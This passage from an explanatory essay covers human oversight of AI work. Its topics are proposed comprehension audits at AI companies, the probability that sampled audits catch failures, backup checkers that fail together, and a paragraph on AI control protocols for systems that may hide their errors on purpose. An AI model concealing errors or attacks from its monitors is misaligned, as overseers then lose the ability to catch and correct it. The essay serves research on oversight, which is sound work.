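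The proposal is more useful on what to do when overseers fall short. The organisation can redesign the system, narrow the overseer's role and add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to people who can exercise it. If it does none of these, the overseer will be blamed for problems that nobody is able to catch.

Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea of a minimum into a procedure for AI companies. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it and call in the people responsible, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. The team must explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

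At least one person on the team must understand each important part of the work. Nobody has to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since even experts often can't. If the team can't show that it understands the work, the company must pause any release that depends on that work until the team can. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

The auditors can only sample. If a share *f* of the company's work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is:

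1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Seventeen audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time if the failure rate were 25%, but only 58% of the time if it were 5%. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding the one team that no longer knows what its agents are doing.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at finding them.

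A larger uncertainty is whether people who can explain a piece of work are also good at finding errors in it. An engineer might explain a program's design clearly and still miss a reversed sign on line 400. Auditors could test this by planting errors in work that teams had already explained. If teams that passed the audit found no more of these errors than teams that failed, the audit would not be measuring the ability to catch mistakes.

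The audits would at least fit into arrangements companies have begun to make. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's commitment to outside evaluators includes testing whether staff understand their work.

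### When other safeguards work better than human skill

The strongest objection to all these proposals, which Gan and Gan raise themselves, is that an organisation may not need skilled people as its backup. If the usual checker fails, the organisation could use a second one, delay the decision or suspend the service until the checker is working again. In those cases it can keep few or no skilled people in reserve.

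This reply is strong. By their formula, a backup checker with a *d*′² of 6.25, working with people who have no special training, would catch about 82% of errors. The best-practised people in the simulation caught only 75% without their checker. A second checker might also cost less than keeping hundreds of reviewers in practice.

But the second checker has to fail at different times and on different errors from the first. Gan and Gan warn that a reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Leading models also agreed with each other much more than human readers did about which sentences were important, so two of them might well overlook the same qualification in a judgment. If both checkers fail together, the untrained staff in this example catch about 13% of errors.

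Delay and suspension don't depend on a second model. They suit software releases, which can usually wait a week, better than emergency medicine or a court filing due that afternoon. As a middle option, an organisation can flag more cases as doubtful. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound items during the interruption, it would catch 50.6% of errors when the checker first failed, up from 21.5%.

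These options matter most when an AI system may be hiding its errors on purpose. Researchers in AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm, have designed procedures in which a weaker but trusted model chooses suspicious outputs for people to audit. Some of these procedures assume that an audit always reveals an attack. Gan and Gan instead model auditors whose skill can fade. In their example, catching 99% of attacks during an interruption would take 6.3 times the skill that the intermediate organisation keeps. Few organisations would pay for that, so stopping the work until the checker is back looks better.

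All of these responses require someone to notice that the checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but a checker that has begun to misread a new kind of contract will keep producing confident answers. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker regularly on new cases for which independent judges have established the right answer. For legal or historical texts, those judges would have to be good close readers. An organisation might therefore manage with far fewer skilled readers than it has today, but having none would be risky.

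### The link that nobody has measured

Nobody has shown that losing interpretive skill makes overseers miss more of an AI system's mistakes. Gan and Gan acknowledge a similar gap in medicine and aviation, where no study has isolated the effect of a change in practice on how well people later detect errors unaided.

The link between reading skill and good oversight could be weak. A mediocre reader with plenty of time and a good checker may catch more errors than an excellent reader with 200 changes to approve in one morning. If so, workload would be the cause of poor oversight, and better reading skill would do little to fix it.

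Gan and Gan propose a study that could help settle this. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, so that researchers could compare teams that had it with teams that didn't. Everyone would take a test without using the tool at the start and at intervals afterwards, and the researchers would record how much unaided work each person did. They would also give extra training to some teams, chosen at random.

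Applying this to reading would require testing people on new texts as well as on errors planted in the AI's ordinary output. If the training restored their scores on new texts but they still missed as many planted errors at work, the cause would more likely be a lack of time or attention than a lack of skill.
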